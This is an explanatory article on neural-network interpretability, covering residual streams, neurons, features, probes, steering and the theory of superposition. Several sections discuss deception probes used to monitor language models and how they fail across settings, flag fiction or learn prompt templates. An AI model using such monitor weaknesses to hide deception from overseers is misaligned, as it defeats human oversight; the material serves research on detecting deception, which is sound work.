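# Specialised features and shared directions in neural networks

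## Neurons, directions and features

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by computing long lists of intermediate numbers. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. One open question is how a network represents a concept that occurs in many settings, as deception does in exams, business letters and novels. The network might have a separate representation of deception for each setting, or use the same one in all of them. The answer matters to anyone who wants to detect or change deception inside a model, because separate representations would each need their own detector.

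### The residual stream

Most of the evidence comes from language models, and nearly all of these are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting list of numbers called its embedding. The list then goes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention part copies information from one token's list to another's, and the feed-forward part works on each token's list separately. Each part computes a new list of the same length and adds it to the token's current list.

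Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are whatever the attention and feed-forward parts of layer $k$ added. A contribution stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it by adding its negative.

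An activation vector is the list of numbers that a layer produces for one token or, in a vision model, for one image. It has a few hundred entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 8,192 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) studied in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. These vectors carry a lot of information about what the model is computing, but they are "opaque to a human reader" (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*).

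In the residual stream, researchers mostly look for meaningful directions rather than interpreting the list of numbers entry by entry. There is no particular reason for any single entry to mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust every matrix that interacts with it, and get a model that behaves identically but has different numbers in every position.

### Reading a direction with a dot product

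A direction is a vector in activation space, usually scaled to length one. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction of length one measures how far the activation vector extends along it. The dot product is calculated by multiplying the matching entries of the two vectors and adding the results.

Suppose activation vectors had only three numbers, and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) represented "this text is in French". For a token with activation vector (2, 1, 2), the reading is 0.6 × 2 + 0 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.8. For a token with activation vector (4, 1, −3), it is 2.4 + 0 − 2.4 = 0. The second vector has larger entries, but its reading is 0 because it is at right angles to the French direction. Someone who looked only at the first entry would wrongly conclude that the second token was the French one, because its first entry is higher.

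The idea that networks represent concepts as directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. Famous early evidence came from word embeddings, where the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", is close to "queen". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every concept has a direction, from a weak version, in which some do. The weak version has a lot of support, but the strong version has known counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting dimensions. The survey treats linearity as an approximation that works in some settings, and most of the debate about specialised and shared representations assumes this approximation.

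If a network represents more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition, the features' directions cannot all be at right angles to one another. The dot product with one direction therefore picks up a little of the others.

### Neurons

Inside a feed-forward layer, single numbers have a better claim to a meaning of their own. In its standard form the layer computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

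and this is easier to follow one hidden unit at a time. Each hidden unit has an input direction (a row of $W_1$). The layer takes the dot product of that direction with the incoming activation vector, adds a constant, and passes the result through a nonlinearity $\sigma$, such as the function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The number that comes out is the unit's activation. The layer then multiplies the unit's output vector (a column of $W_2$) by the activation and adds the product to the residual stream. Many newer models use a variant that multiplies two such dot products together, one of them acting as a gate.

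A neuron is one of these hidden units, and its activation is its value after the nonlinearity, as defined in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The nonlinearity acts on each hidden unit separately, so rotating this space would change what the model computes. This makes the individual axes special, unlike those of the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word "neuron" for axes that are special in this sense. The nonlinearity encourages features to line up with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

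A neuron can be described by what activates it and by what it adds to the residual stream. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) emphasise what it adds: whenever a neuron is active, it adds the same fixed vector, scaled by an amount that depends on the context.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several that seem unrelated. The best-known polysemantic neuron, in an image model, responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Concepts that seem unrelated may still be connected in a way that isn't obvious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata describes a neuron that detected the letters "iy" early in training, then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might call it an arbitrary mixture. Tigges and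 colleagues make the more general point that whether a neuron is considered polysemantic can depend on what one counts as a single concept.

A monosemantic neuron is also not necessarily specialised. A neuron that responds to deception everywhere and one that responds only to deception in exams would both be monosemantic. They differ in how broad their concept is, which is how specialised features differ from shared directions.

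### What researchers mean by a feature

"Feature" is the central word in this literature and people use it in at least three ways.

Some researchers use "feature" to mean a human concept. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable property of the input that the model's activations encode. For the token "dog", the features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". But networks may also represent things for which people have no concept, and this definition leaves those out. *Toy Models of Superposition* gives the example of AlphaFold, the protein-structure model, which might well rely on some chemical regularity that no chemist has yet described.

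Others define a feature as a variable that the network uses, whether or not anyone can name it. Barez and colleagues require that a feature both predict the presence of a concept and have a causal effect on the behaviour associated with that concept. Elhage and colleagues instead define a feature as a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though they admit this definition is slightly circular.

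Still others use "feature" to mean whatever a tool for finding features returns. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild activation vectors from a few active units out of a large set. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explicitly adopts this usage, calling the autoencoder's units features.

Definitions of "feature" differ mostly because people need the word for different purposes. People interpreting a model want something they can name, theorists want the variables the network itself uses, and experimenters need a word for what their tool returns. But these definitions give different answers to the question at hand. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has a unit that is active only on deception in exams. This settles that a "deception in exams" feature exists if a feature is whatever the tool returns, but leaves the question open if a feature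 is a variable the network uses, because the autoencoder may have combined two things that the network keeps separate.

The safest usage is that of *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026), which reserves "feature" for what the network represents and calls a unit of the autoencoder a latent. Each latent has its own direction, and it may or may not match a feature. A specialised feature represents a concept only in a narrow context, while a shared direction is a single direction that represents the concept in every context where it occurs.

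### Probes and steering

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a named property from activation vectors. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how to train a probe for deception. They feed each of a set of plain factual statements to the model twice as if it were the model's own reply, once after an instruction to play an honest person and once after an instruction to play a deceptive one. They record the residual stream at one layer for each token of the reply except the last five, so that the probe cannot rely on whether the statement turns out to be true. Then they fit a logistic regression to predict which instruction the model had received.

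Logistic regression produces a weight for every entry of the activation vector, plus a constant. The weights form a vector, and the probe's score is the dot product of that vector with the activation vector. A linear probe is thus a direction and a cut-off. The usual measure of its success is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

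Steering is the matching intervention. Researchers add or remove a direction during a run and see how behaviour changes. In the three-number example, adding twice the French direction turns (2, 1, 2) into (3.2, 1, 3.6) and raises the reading from 2.8 to 4.8. If the model then writes more French, the direction affects the output. Probing and steering can give different results. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that a successful probe shows only that the property can be decoded from the layer, not that the rest of the network uses it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports such gaps between detecting deception and controlling it.

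### Deception in exams, business letters and fiction

A language model may process deception in three settings: a student cheating in an exam, a business letter that misleads a customer, and a character in a novel who lies. The model could have one deception direction $d$ that it adds to a direction for the setting, so that it represents the cheating as "exam" plus $d$ and the misleading letter as "letter" plus $d$. It could instead have a separate feature for each case, with directions $e_{\text{exam}}$, $e_{\text{letter}}$ and $e_{\text{fiction}}$ that have little in common. Or it could have both a general direction and some specialised features.

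Now train a probe on business letters only, honest ones against deceptive ones, and try it on exams.

If letters and exams share one deception direction, $d$, then deceptive and honest letters differ by $d$, and the probe learns $d$. Deceptive exams should then outscore honest exams by the same margin, although the cut-off may need adjusting because exams as a group might score higher or lower than letters.

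With separate features, the probe learns $e_{\text{letter}}$. If that is at right angles to $e_{\text{exam}}$, a deceptive exam scores no higher than an honest one and the AUC drops to about 0.5. If the two directions overlap somewhat, the AUC is somewhat higher. If they point in partly opposite directions, the probe does worse than guessing. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a deception probe can in practice be near perfect on the kind of data it was trained on and below chance elsewhere.

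When the network has both a shared direction $d$ and specialised directions, the probe learns some mixture of them. If these directions all have length one and are at right angles, and the probe weights $d$ and $e_{\text{letter}}$ equally, the margin on exams is half the margin on letters. Whether half is enough depends on how noisy the readings are.

Real results are harder to interpret. A probe may fail on exams even if a shared direction exists, since the training may have settled on $e_{\text{letter}}$ simply because it separated the letters well. Ying and colleagues make this argument about truthfulness. They found that training on all their domains together could recover a direction that worked across them, even where probes trained on one domain had failed on another. A probe may also detect something other than deception, such as a salesman's tone in business letters. Yoo and Skapars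 (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found that the directions a probe weights most heavily appear to encode surface features of its training data.

A probe's success can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But the lies on all three subjects came from the same prompt template, so the probe may have learned the template.

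A novelist who writes a lying character is not deceiving anybody. A deception direction that covers all three settings would still respond to the novel, which would be a false alarm for someone monitoring a model. Natarajan and colleagues describe deception probes that flag fiction and role-play. This could be evidence for a very general deception direction, or evidence that the probes detect something broader, such as the difference between factual and invented text.

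### Specialised neurons, directions, latents, experts and labels

The same question applies to parts of a model other than directions, and to parts of the tools, and the answers may differ.

A network can have specialised neurons and still represent a concept with a shared direction. For example, three neurons might respond separately to deceptive exams, deceptive letters and deceptive fiction, but all add the same deception direction to the residual stream. A researcher could then correctly report specialisation from studying the neurons, or a shared direction from training a probe on the residual stream. Neurons can also be more specialised in larger networks. Cammarata found that in small vision models one neuron covers many kinds of car, and that in larger models neurons for specific cars replace it.

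Latents depend on the sparse autoencoder as well as on the network. For the same network, a larger autoencoder often has several narrow latents where a smaller one has a single broad latent.

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to a few of many parallel sub-networks, called experts, each of which contains many neurons. An expert could handle a wide range of text even if each neuron inside it responded to only a narrow range.

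A label, the description that a person or program attaches to one of these units, may not match what the unit does. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that contributes the name "John" both when the text concerns the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and when it concerns the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs seem to mix two unrelated topics, but its output is the same for both. Its automatic label, written from the text that activates it, does not mention John.

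## Dedicated units, combinations and overlapping directions

Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted local representations, which give each thing its own unit, with distributed ones, in which each thing is a pattern over many units and each unit helps to represent many things. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated several such codes with coloured shapes. Olah (2023) used the same shapes in an informal note, *Distributed Representations: Composition & Superposition*, to argue that "distributed" covers two different strategies: composition, which builds a representation from reusable parts, and superposition.

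Suppose a network processes one object at a time. Each object is red, blue, green or yellow, and is a circle, square, triangle or star, so the network has sixteen coloured shapes to distinguish.

### Sixteen directions or eight

The local code has sixteen units, one for each coloured shape, and exactly one is on at a time. Each coloured shape therefore has its own direction, at right angles to the other fifteen. The composed code has eight units, four for colours and four for shapes, and a red circle turns on the "red" and "circle" units. A network could similarly represent deception in exams with a separate feature, as in the local code, or by adding a general deception direction to an exam direction, as in the composed code.

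The difference between eight and sixteen directions is small, but it grows quickly with the number of properties. With $k$ properties that have $n$ values each, the composed code needs $n \times k$ directions and the dedicated code needs $n^k$. For six properties with ten values each, that is 60 directions compared with a million.

In exchange, the composed code has two units on for each object instead of one. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves something similar for networks whose activation vectors are sums of a few feature directions. Informally, if one removes a word from a suitable dictionary and still describes every situation perfectly, some situation will need twice as many words.

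Whether a code is local also depends on which property of the input is being considered, as *Localist representation can improve efficiency for detection and counting* points out for almost all representations. The composed code is local for colours, since one unit stands for red, but distributed for coloured shapes, since no single unit stands for a red circle.

### Generalising to an unseen combination

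Suppose a readout in a later layer is trained to detect red, and the training images include every coloured shape except red stars. In the composed code, the readout learns a positive weight on the red unit. A red star also turns that unit on, so the readout detects red stars without having been trained on them. In the dedicated code, the readout has to learn separate weights for red circles, red squares and red triangles. The red-star unit was never on during training, so training never adjusted its weight, and the readout misses the first red star.

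If the training images had included red stars, a linear probe for red would have worked on both codes. Olah points out that it would still be odd to say the dedicated code has a "red" feature, because the probe only adds up four units. As with the deception probe trained on letters and tried on exams, we can tell the two codes apart only by testing the probe on a combination missing from its training data.

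Hinton and colleagues valued this automatic generalisation, but they also described how a network with reusable parts could still learn narrow facts. Suppose a network learns that chimpanzees like onions, and its pattern for a chimpanzee has one part common to all apes and another specific to chimpanzees. Learning changes the connections from both parts, so the network will also predict that gorillas like onions. If it then learns that gibbons and orangutans dislike them, the corrections undo the change to the connections from the ape part, and the connections from the chimpanzee part still store the fact.

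Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what representations must look like for a model to generalise reliably to unseen combinations. They required every linear readout trained on a permitted subset of the combinations to classify all combinations correctly, and to assign the same probabilities whichever permitted subset it had learned from. For properties with two values each, under standard training, they proved that every activation vector must be a sum of one part per property. They also proved that the difference between red and blue, for example, must be at right angles to the difference between circle and square. The result does not require the values of a single property to be at right angles to each other, so red and blue may overlap.

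Real vision models fit this only partly. In the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families, sums of this kind explained roughly 40 to 60 per cent of the variation that the readouts could use, compared with 12 to 42 per cent for a random baseline. Models that fitted better were also more accurate on unseen combinations, but this is a correlation, and real models are unlikely to meet the requirement of identical probabilities. The results are stronger evidence that composition helps generalisation than that generalisation requires it.

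### Picking out "red circle or blue square"

Dedicated units are better for arbitrary groupings. Suppose a later neuron should respond to red circles and blue squares, but not to red squares or blue circles. With sixteen units, it needs only a positive weight on two of them. With eight, no choice of weights works. If $t$ is the neuron's threshold, the weights would have to satisfy

$$w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}} > t, \qquad w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{square}} > t,$$
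$$w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{square}} \le t, \qquad w_{\text{blue}} + w_{\text{circle}} \le t.$$

Adding the first two conditions shows that the sum of the four weights is greater than $2t$, and adding the last two shows that it is at most $2t$. Hinton and colleagues gave a version of this argument for dots with x and y coordinates.

The limit applies only to a single linear readout. A feed-forward layer can build a red-circle neuron, which responds only when "red" and "circle" are both on, and the next layer can use it. The network also doesn't need a dedicated unit for every combination. It could add one unit for red circles and one for blue squares to its existing eight, and represent the other fourteen coloured shapes by combining colour and shape units. *Grandmother Cells and Distributed Representations* raises the possibility that parts of the cortex also contain both highly local and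 highly distributed coding.

The composed code has a more serious problem when the picture contains two objects. A red circle and a blue square together turn on "red", "blue", "circle" and "square", but so do a red square and a blue circle, so the code doesn't record which colour goes with which shape. This is called the binding problem, and the dedicated code doesn't have it.

In *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024), Wattenberg and Viégas survey ways to solve the binding problem without dedicated units. For example, a network could multiply the second object's features by a fixed matrix before adding them to the first object's. "Red" would then have one direction for the first object and another, which they call an echo, for the second. They leave open whether real networks work this way. If they do, a researcher who finds two directions for "red" might mistake one concept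 in two positions for two specialised concepts.

### Sixteen coloured shapes in four dimensions

Four on–off units have $2^4 = 16$ possible patterns, which is enough for all the coloured shapes. This is the densest of Thorpe's codes. If "on" is 1, "off" is −1, and the patterns are assigned arbitrarily, a red circle might be (1, 1, −1, 1).

Each pattern's dot product with itself is 4, and its dot product with any other pattern is at most 2. To detect a red circle, a readout can take the dot product with the red-circle pattern, subtract 2, and replace negative results with zero. The result is 2 for a red circle and 0 for every other coloured shape. The network can identify each object exactly even though the sixteen directions overlap heavily. Representing sixteen features in four dimensions in this way is an example of superposition.

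The dense code works because only one object appears at a time. Two objects with opposite patterns would add up to zero, the same as an empty picture. Hinton and colleagues showed a similar limit in 1986: units covering large, overlapping areas can locate a single point more accurately than the same number of units covering small areas, but this breaks down when many points are present at once. The dense code also makes colours hard to detect. The four red objects have arbitrary patterns, so usually no linear readout separates them from the rest.

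### Whether composition and superposition compete

Olah argues that composition and superposition compete for the same activation patterns, because a network that uses more patterns to represent combinations of features has fewer left for additional features. A set of $m$ on–off units has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can occur in any combination, the network needs a different pattern for each of the $2^n$ combinations, so $n$ cannot be larger than $m$. If the features never occur together, the network needs only one pattern per feature and can represent up to $2^m$ features, although it needs a nonlinearity to read them.

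The first premise is true of on–off units, but activation vectors contain real numbers. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that a finite number of dimensions limits the number of patterns only if precision is also limited. If each number had 256 distinguishable values, $m$ numbers could form $2^{8m}$ patterns. By counting alone, they could store $8m$ features that can occur in any combination, rather than $m$.

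Olah's limit still holds for linear readouts, but for a different reason. Uselis and colleagues proved that linear readouts can recover $k$ properties in every combination only if the activation vectors have at least $k$ dimensions. Greater precision does not lower this minimum. A network could store eight features in the binary digits of one number, but linear readouts could not recover them all.

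The premise about nonlinearity holds for the densest codes but is too strong in general. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved that linear readouts can recover exponentially many features if few are active at once. Composition still requires more dimensions, because it makes more features active together. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the results, the number of dimensions required grows almost as the square of the number of active features with a linear readout, and roughly in proportion to that number with the best nonlinear methods.

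The conclusion holds in full only for features that combine freely, as Olah recognises. Most features are absent most of the time, and many exclude one another. The eight colours and shapes have $2^8 = 256$ on–off combinations, but a single object can produce only 16 of them, so a network need not reserve patterns for the other 240. It can represent all eight features in four dimensions by using the first two numbers for colour:

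- red is (1, 1) and green is (−1, −1)
- blue is (1, −1) and yellow is (−1, 1)

The last two numbers represent shape in the same way. Red and green point in opposite directions, but no object is both. Every colour is at right angles to every shape, so a readout for red will work on red stars even if it was trained without any. This code uses both composition and superposition, which conflict only for combinations of features that actually occur.

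### Broad features and overlapping directions

The two four-dimensional codes use the same sixteen patterns and differ only in which coloured shape gets which pattern. In one of them the first two numbers always give the colour, and in the other the assignment is arbitrary. How broad the features are is therefore a separate question from whether their directions overlap, and all four combinations are possible:

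| | Directions at right angles | Overlapping directions |
|---|---|---|
| Broad features: colours and shapes | 8 features in 8 dimensions | 8 features in 4 dimensions |
| Narrow features: coloured shapes | 16 features in 16 dimensions | 16 features in 4 dimensions |

Neurons can be polysemantic even when feature directions are orthogonal and there are no more features than dimensions. Suppose "red" is (1, 0) and "circle" is (0, 1), so that each has its own neuron. Rotating both by 45° gives about (0.71, 0.71) for red and (−0.71, 0.71) for circle. Each neuron now responds to both features. (If the first neuron's activation can't go below zero, it needs a positive baseline for "circle" to lower.) But the dot product of the two directions is still zero and there are still only two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Olah calls this the trivial sense in which a representation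 can be distributed.

Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough dimensions to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues on small networks of this kind, in which the random starting weights sometimes put several features on the same neuron and training kept them there. Elhage and colleagues found that neurons in toy networks became polysemantic as features became rarer, as one would expect if superposition were the cause. But according to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained model.

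*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025), a study of a vision-language model, describes a neuron that responded most strongly to squares, circles and the colour pink. The study hypothesises that such sharing leads the model to confuse which colour belongs to which shape. That may be right, but two features can share every neuron without being confused, as in the rotated example. A composed code can also mix up the colours of two objects even if no features share a neuron.

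### Features for single training examples

The narrowest feature would represent a single training example. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, found such features in very small networks. They trained the networks to compress each input into two numbers and then rebuild it, using different numbers of training examples. The inputs had 10,000 features, each present with a probability of 1 in 1,000.

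With few training examples, the directions of the 10,000 features formed a messy scatter, but the examples' activation vectors lay at even intervals around a circle. The network was storing examples instead of features. With 5,000 or more examples, it stored five of the features in a pentagon and mostly ignored the rest. Between these two ranges, the arrangement was hard to interpret, and the error on new inputs rose before falling again.

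Directions overlap in both cases, but the features differ in breadth. A feature for a single example is useless on new inputs, but it takes little capacity to store because the network never processes two training examples at once. Sixteen coloured shapes fit into four dimensions for the same reason.

Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, repeated the experiment and found the same pattern, though general features appeared at about 20,000 examples instead of 5,000. In further tests, networks learned general features once the training data contained each feature about ten times, although this rule fitted less well in networks with more dimensions. One explanation is that a feature has to appear in several different combinations before a network can separate it from whatever accompanies it.

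Jermyn also trained a tiny network on 30,000 examples in which one example appeared five times. The network stored both that specific example and four general features. Without the repetition, it would have stored five general features. Henighan and colleagues suggested that language models might memorise passages of text in a similar way, but they did not test this.

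## When features share dimensions: the theory of superposition

Henighan and colleagues adapted their small networks from a model that Elhage and colleagues built to find out when a network stores more features than it has dimensions. The inputs are artificial, so the researchers know exactly which features the inputs contain, which nobody knows for a real network.

### The toy model

Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one for each feature. A feature is usually absent, with a value of 0, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a smaller number $m$ of dimensions and then tries to rebuild it:

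$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of one feature, so $h$ is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by that feature's value. To rebuild feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$, adds a constant $b_i$ (the bias) and applies the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

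Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise the loss

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. Importance stands in for how much a real network would gain from representing the feature. In a network that classifies dogs by breed, floppy ears would be more important than most other features.

A trained network can handle a feature in three ways. It may not represent the feature, so that $W_i$ is close to zero. It may give the feature its own dimension, with $W_i$ at right angles to every other feature's direction. Or it may store the feature in superposition, with $W_i$ overlapping the directions of other features.

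Elhage and colleagues trained networks to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network gave the two most important a dimension each and did not store the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored the four most important as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

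### Why the ReLU matters

Without the ReLU, the network stores the $m$ most important features and ignores the rest, however rare they are. Its loss is roughly

$$\sum_i I_i\,(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, the error in reading one feature caused by other features whose directions overlap with it. Every overlap adds to the loss, and in this linear network this increase always cancels the gain from representing an extra feature.

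With the ReLU, the loss on inputs that contain a single feature at full strength becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\,\bigl(1 - \text{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\bigr)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,\text{ReLU}(W_i \cdot W_j + b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps no longer cause errors, because the ReLU sets them to zero. A slightly negative bias also removes small positive overlaps, but it makes the outputs for active features slightly too low unless the network lengthens their directions to compensate.

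This filtering can fail when several features are active together. Shi and colleagues give the example of three directions in a plane, 120° apart, so that each pair has a dot product of −½. If only one feature is active, the network can rebuild it exactly. But if all three are equally active, their directions add up to zero, and no readout can distinguish this from an empty input.

### Two features in one dimension

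The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose both features are either 0 or 1, are independent, and are each active 5% of the time. The network stores them in opposite directions:

$$h = x_1 - x_2$$

It then estimates $x_1$ as $\text{ReLU}(h)$ and $x_2$ as $\text{ReLU}(-h)$. If only $x_1$ is active, $h$ is 1 and the estimates are 1 and 0. If only $x_2$ is active, $h$ is −1 and the estimates are 0 and 1. Both estimates are also correct when neither feature is active.

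The network fails only when both features are active, because $h$ is then 0 and both outputs are 0. This happens on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of all inputs, or 1 in 39 of the inputs with at least one active feature (9.75% of the total). For each feature, the average squared error is 0.0025, compared with a variance of 0.0475. The ReLU readout therefore explains about 95% of the variance, and this share approaches 100% as the features become rarer.

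A linear readout can't do this. Its best estimate of $x_1$ is $0.05 + h/2$, which gives 0.55 when only $x_1$ is active and −0.45 when only $x_2$ is active. The second value should be 0, but a linear readout can't cut off negative values. The estimate explains exactly half the variance in $x_1$, however rare the features are. This limit applies to estimating the feature's value. A probe that only has to rank inputs does much better, with an AUC of about 0.98, because $h$ is almost always higher when $x_1$ is active.

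The same example shows how frequency and importance decide a feature's fate. Let $x_1$ have importance 1, $x_2$ have importance $I$, and each be active with probability $p$. The network can do one of three things:

- ignore $x_2$ and always output its average, at a cost of $I\,p(1-p)$
- ignore $x_1$ in the same way, at a cost of $p(1-p)$
- store both in opposite directions, at a cost of $(1+I)\,p^2$

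If two features are each active 5% of the time, sharing a dimension gives the lowest loss unless one feature is more than 18 times as important as the other. At 25%, it does so only if neither feature is more than twice as important as the other. Once each is active a third of the time or more, sharing never gives the lowest loss.

Elhage and colleagues trained networks on a version of this problem in which active features take values between 0 and 1. They varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and its frequency from 1% to 100%. The boundaries between the three outcomes were abrupt, as the calculation would suggest, because the best code switches directly to another option once that option has a lower loss.

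### Fractions of a dimension

To measure how much of a dimension feature $i$ gets, Elhage and colleagues defined its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat{W}_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length one. The sum includes feature $i$ itself. A feature at right angles to all the others therefore has a dimensionality of 1, and each member of an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = ½. Features in a triangle get ⅔ of a dimension each, and features in a pentagon get ⅖.

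These fractions can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the other four moved closer. Below a certain frequency, the network stopped representing that feature and arranged the remaining four in two opposite pairs.

In a larger experiment, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the average number of dimensions per feature stayed at ½ over a wide range as features became rarer, rather than falling smoothly, because the network kept arranging features in opposite pairs. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this tidy geometry is partly specific to the toy model, and the budget is probably more useful for thinking about real networks.

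### How the readout affects the width needed

The number of features a layer can usefully store depends on how later layers or researchers read them. Suppose there are $n$ possible features and at most $k$ are active at once.

A linear readout, which uses the same weights for every input, needs a width $m$ that grows almost as $k^2$, and a rough argument shows why. When there are many more features than dimensions, at least one pair of directions must have a dot product of about $1/\sqrt{m}$ or more, even in the best arrangement. If $k$ active features each shift a reading by this amount the same way, the total error is $k/\sqrt{m}$. Keeping the error below a fixed limit then requires $m$ to grow as $k^2$. No other linear readout can do much better, because Garg and colleagues' proof covers any linear map that must work on every combination of active features.

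For each input, sparse optimisation searches for a small set of features that would together produce $h$. As Shi and colleagues explain, this can recover every combination exactly with a width proportional to $k\log(n/k)$, provided the directions are suitably arranged, as random directions usually are. The search requires more computation than a linear readout because it takes many steps instead of one.

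The quadratic requirement is also a worst case. Disturbances from different features usually have different signs and partly cancel, so the typical error is closer to $\sqrt{k/m}$. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that for random directions and any given set of active features, a linear readout succeeds with high probability at a width of about $k \log n$. With no noise and 20 active features, Vompa's formula gives about 3,060 dimensions as enough to read a million features to within 0.5 with 99% probability. With 40 active features, that number doubles instead of quadrupling.

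These results imply that a layer could represent a great many specialised features. They also mean that a poor linear estimate of a feature is weak evidence that the layer lacks it, since a nonlinear readout may still recover the feature accurately.

### Computing new features

A network has to compute its features as well as store them. For example, a layer could compute a specialised feature for deception in exams as the AND of "deception" and "exam", so that it is active only when both of those are. Computing many features of this kind takes more room than storing them.

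Elhage and colleagues tested whether neurons could share computation by training networks to output the absolute values of 100 features using 40 neurons. The obvious method uses one neuron for a feature's positive values and another for its negative values, so 40 neurons would cover only 20 features. Once the features were rare enough, the networks handled more features than they had neurons.

Some of the neurons were shared unevenly between features. Suppose a neuron has input weights of 2 for $x_1$ and −½ for $x_2$, and output weights of ½ and 2. When $x_1$ is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which gives the correct value of 1 for the first output but a wrong value of 4 for the second. When $x_2$ is −1, the activation is ½, which gives the correct value of 1 for the second output and a small error of ¼ in the first. Almost all of the interference therefore affects the second output. Another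 neuron pushes that output far below zero whenever $x_1$ would disturb it, and the final ReLU turns the result into 0.

The main theoretical result in Shi and colleagues' survey comes from Adler and Shavit, who considered networks that must be able to compute any requested list of $q$ pairwise ANDs, in any order. Specifying one of the possible lists takes about $q \log q$ bits, which must be stored in the weights. A network with a fixed number of layers of width $m$ has roughly $m^2$ weights, so its width must be at least about $\sqrt{q \log q}$. Storing the results takes only about $\log q$ dimensions if few are active at once. Ignoring constants, computing a million ANDs would require a width of about 4,500, while storing the results would require about 20 dimensions.

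This limit applies to networks that must handle any list of ANDs, and a particular set can need a smaller network. In a construction by Hänni and colleagues, each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and is active when at least two of them are on. Each AND can be read by averaging the neurons connected to both of its inputs. Hänni and colleagues also showed that suitable random layers make all pairwise ANDs approximately readable without any training. A probe for deception in exams could therefore succeed on a layer that has learned no such feature.

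It is less clear whether training finds efficient shared computation. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features, and its loss was lower than that of a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which suggested shared computation. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the set-up had accidentally mixed the features together in the target, and the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained on the task without the mixing. With squared error, the network handled only half the features. With the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily, it spread each feature over 5 to 7 neurons and handled all of them. So the choice of loss can determine whether a network shares its neurons between features, even when the task and the number of neurons stay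 the same.

### Features that occur together

The calculations so far treat features as independent, but fur and ears tend to appear in the same pictures. Features that are often active together also interfere often, so Elhage and colleagues' networks put them at right angles when there was room. When there wasn't, the networks placed the features' directions close together. With still less room, they merged the two features into one direction, which represented their sum and lost the difference.

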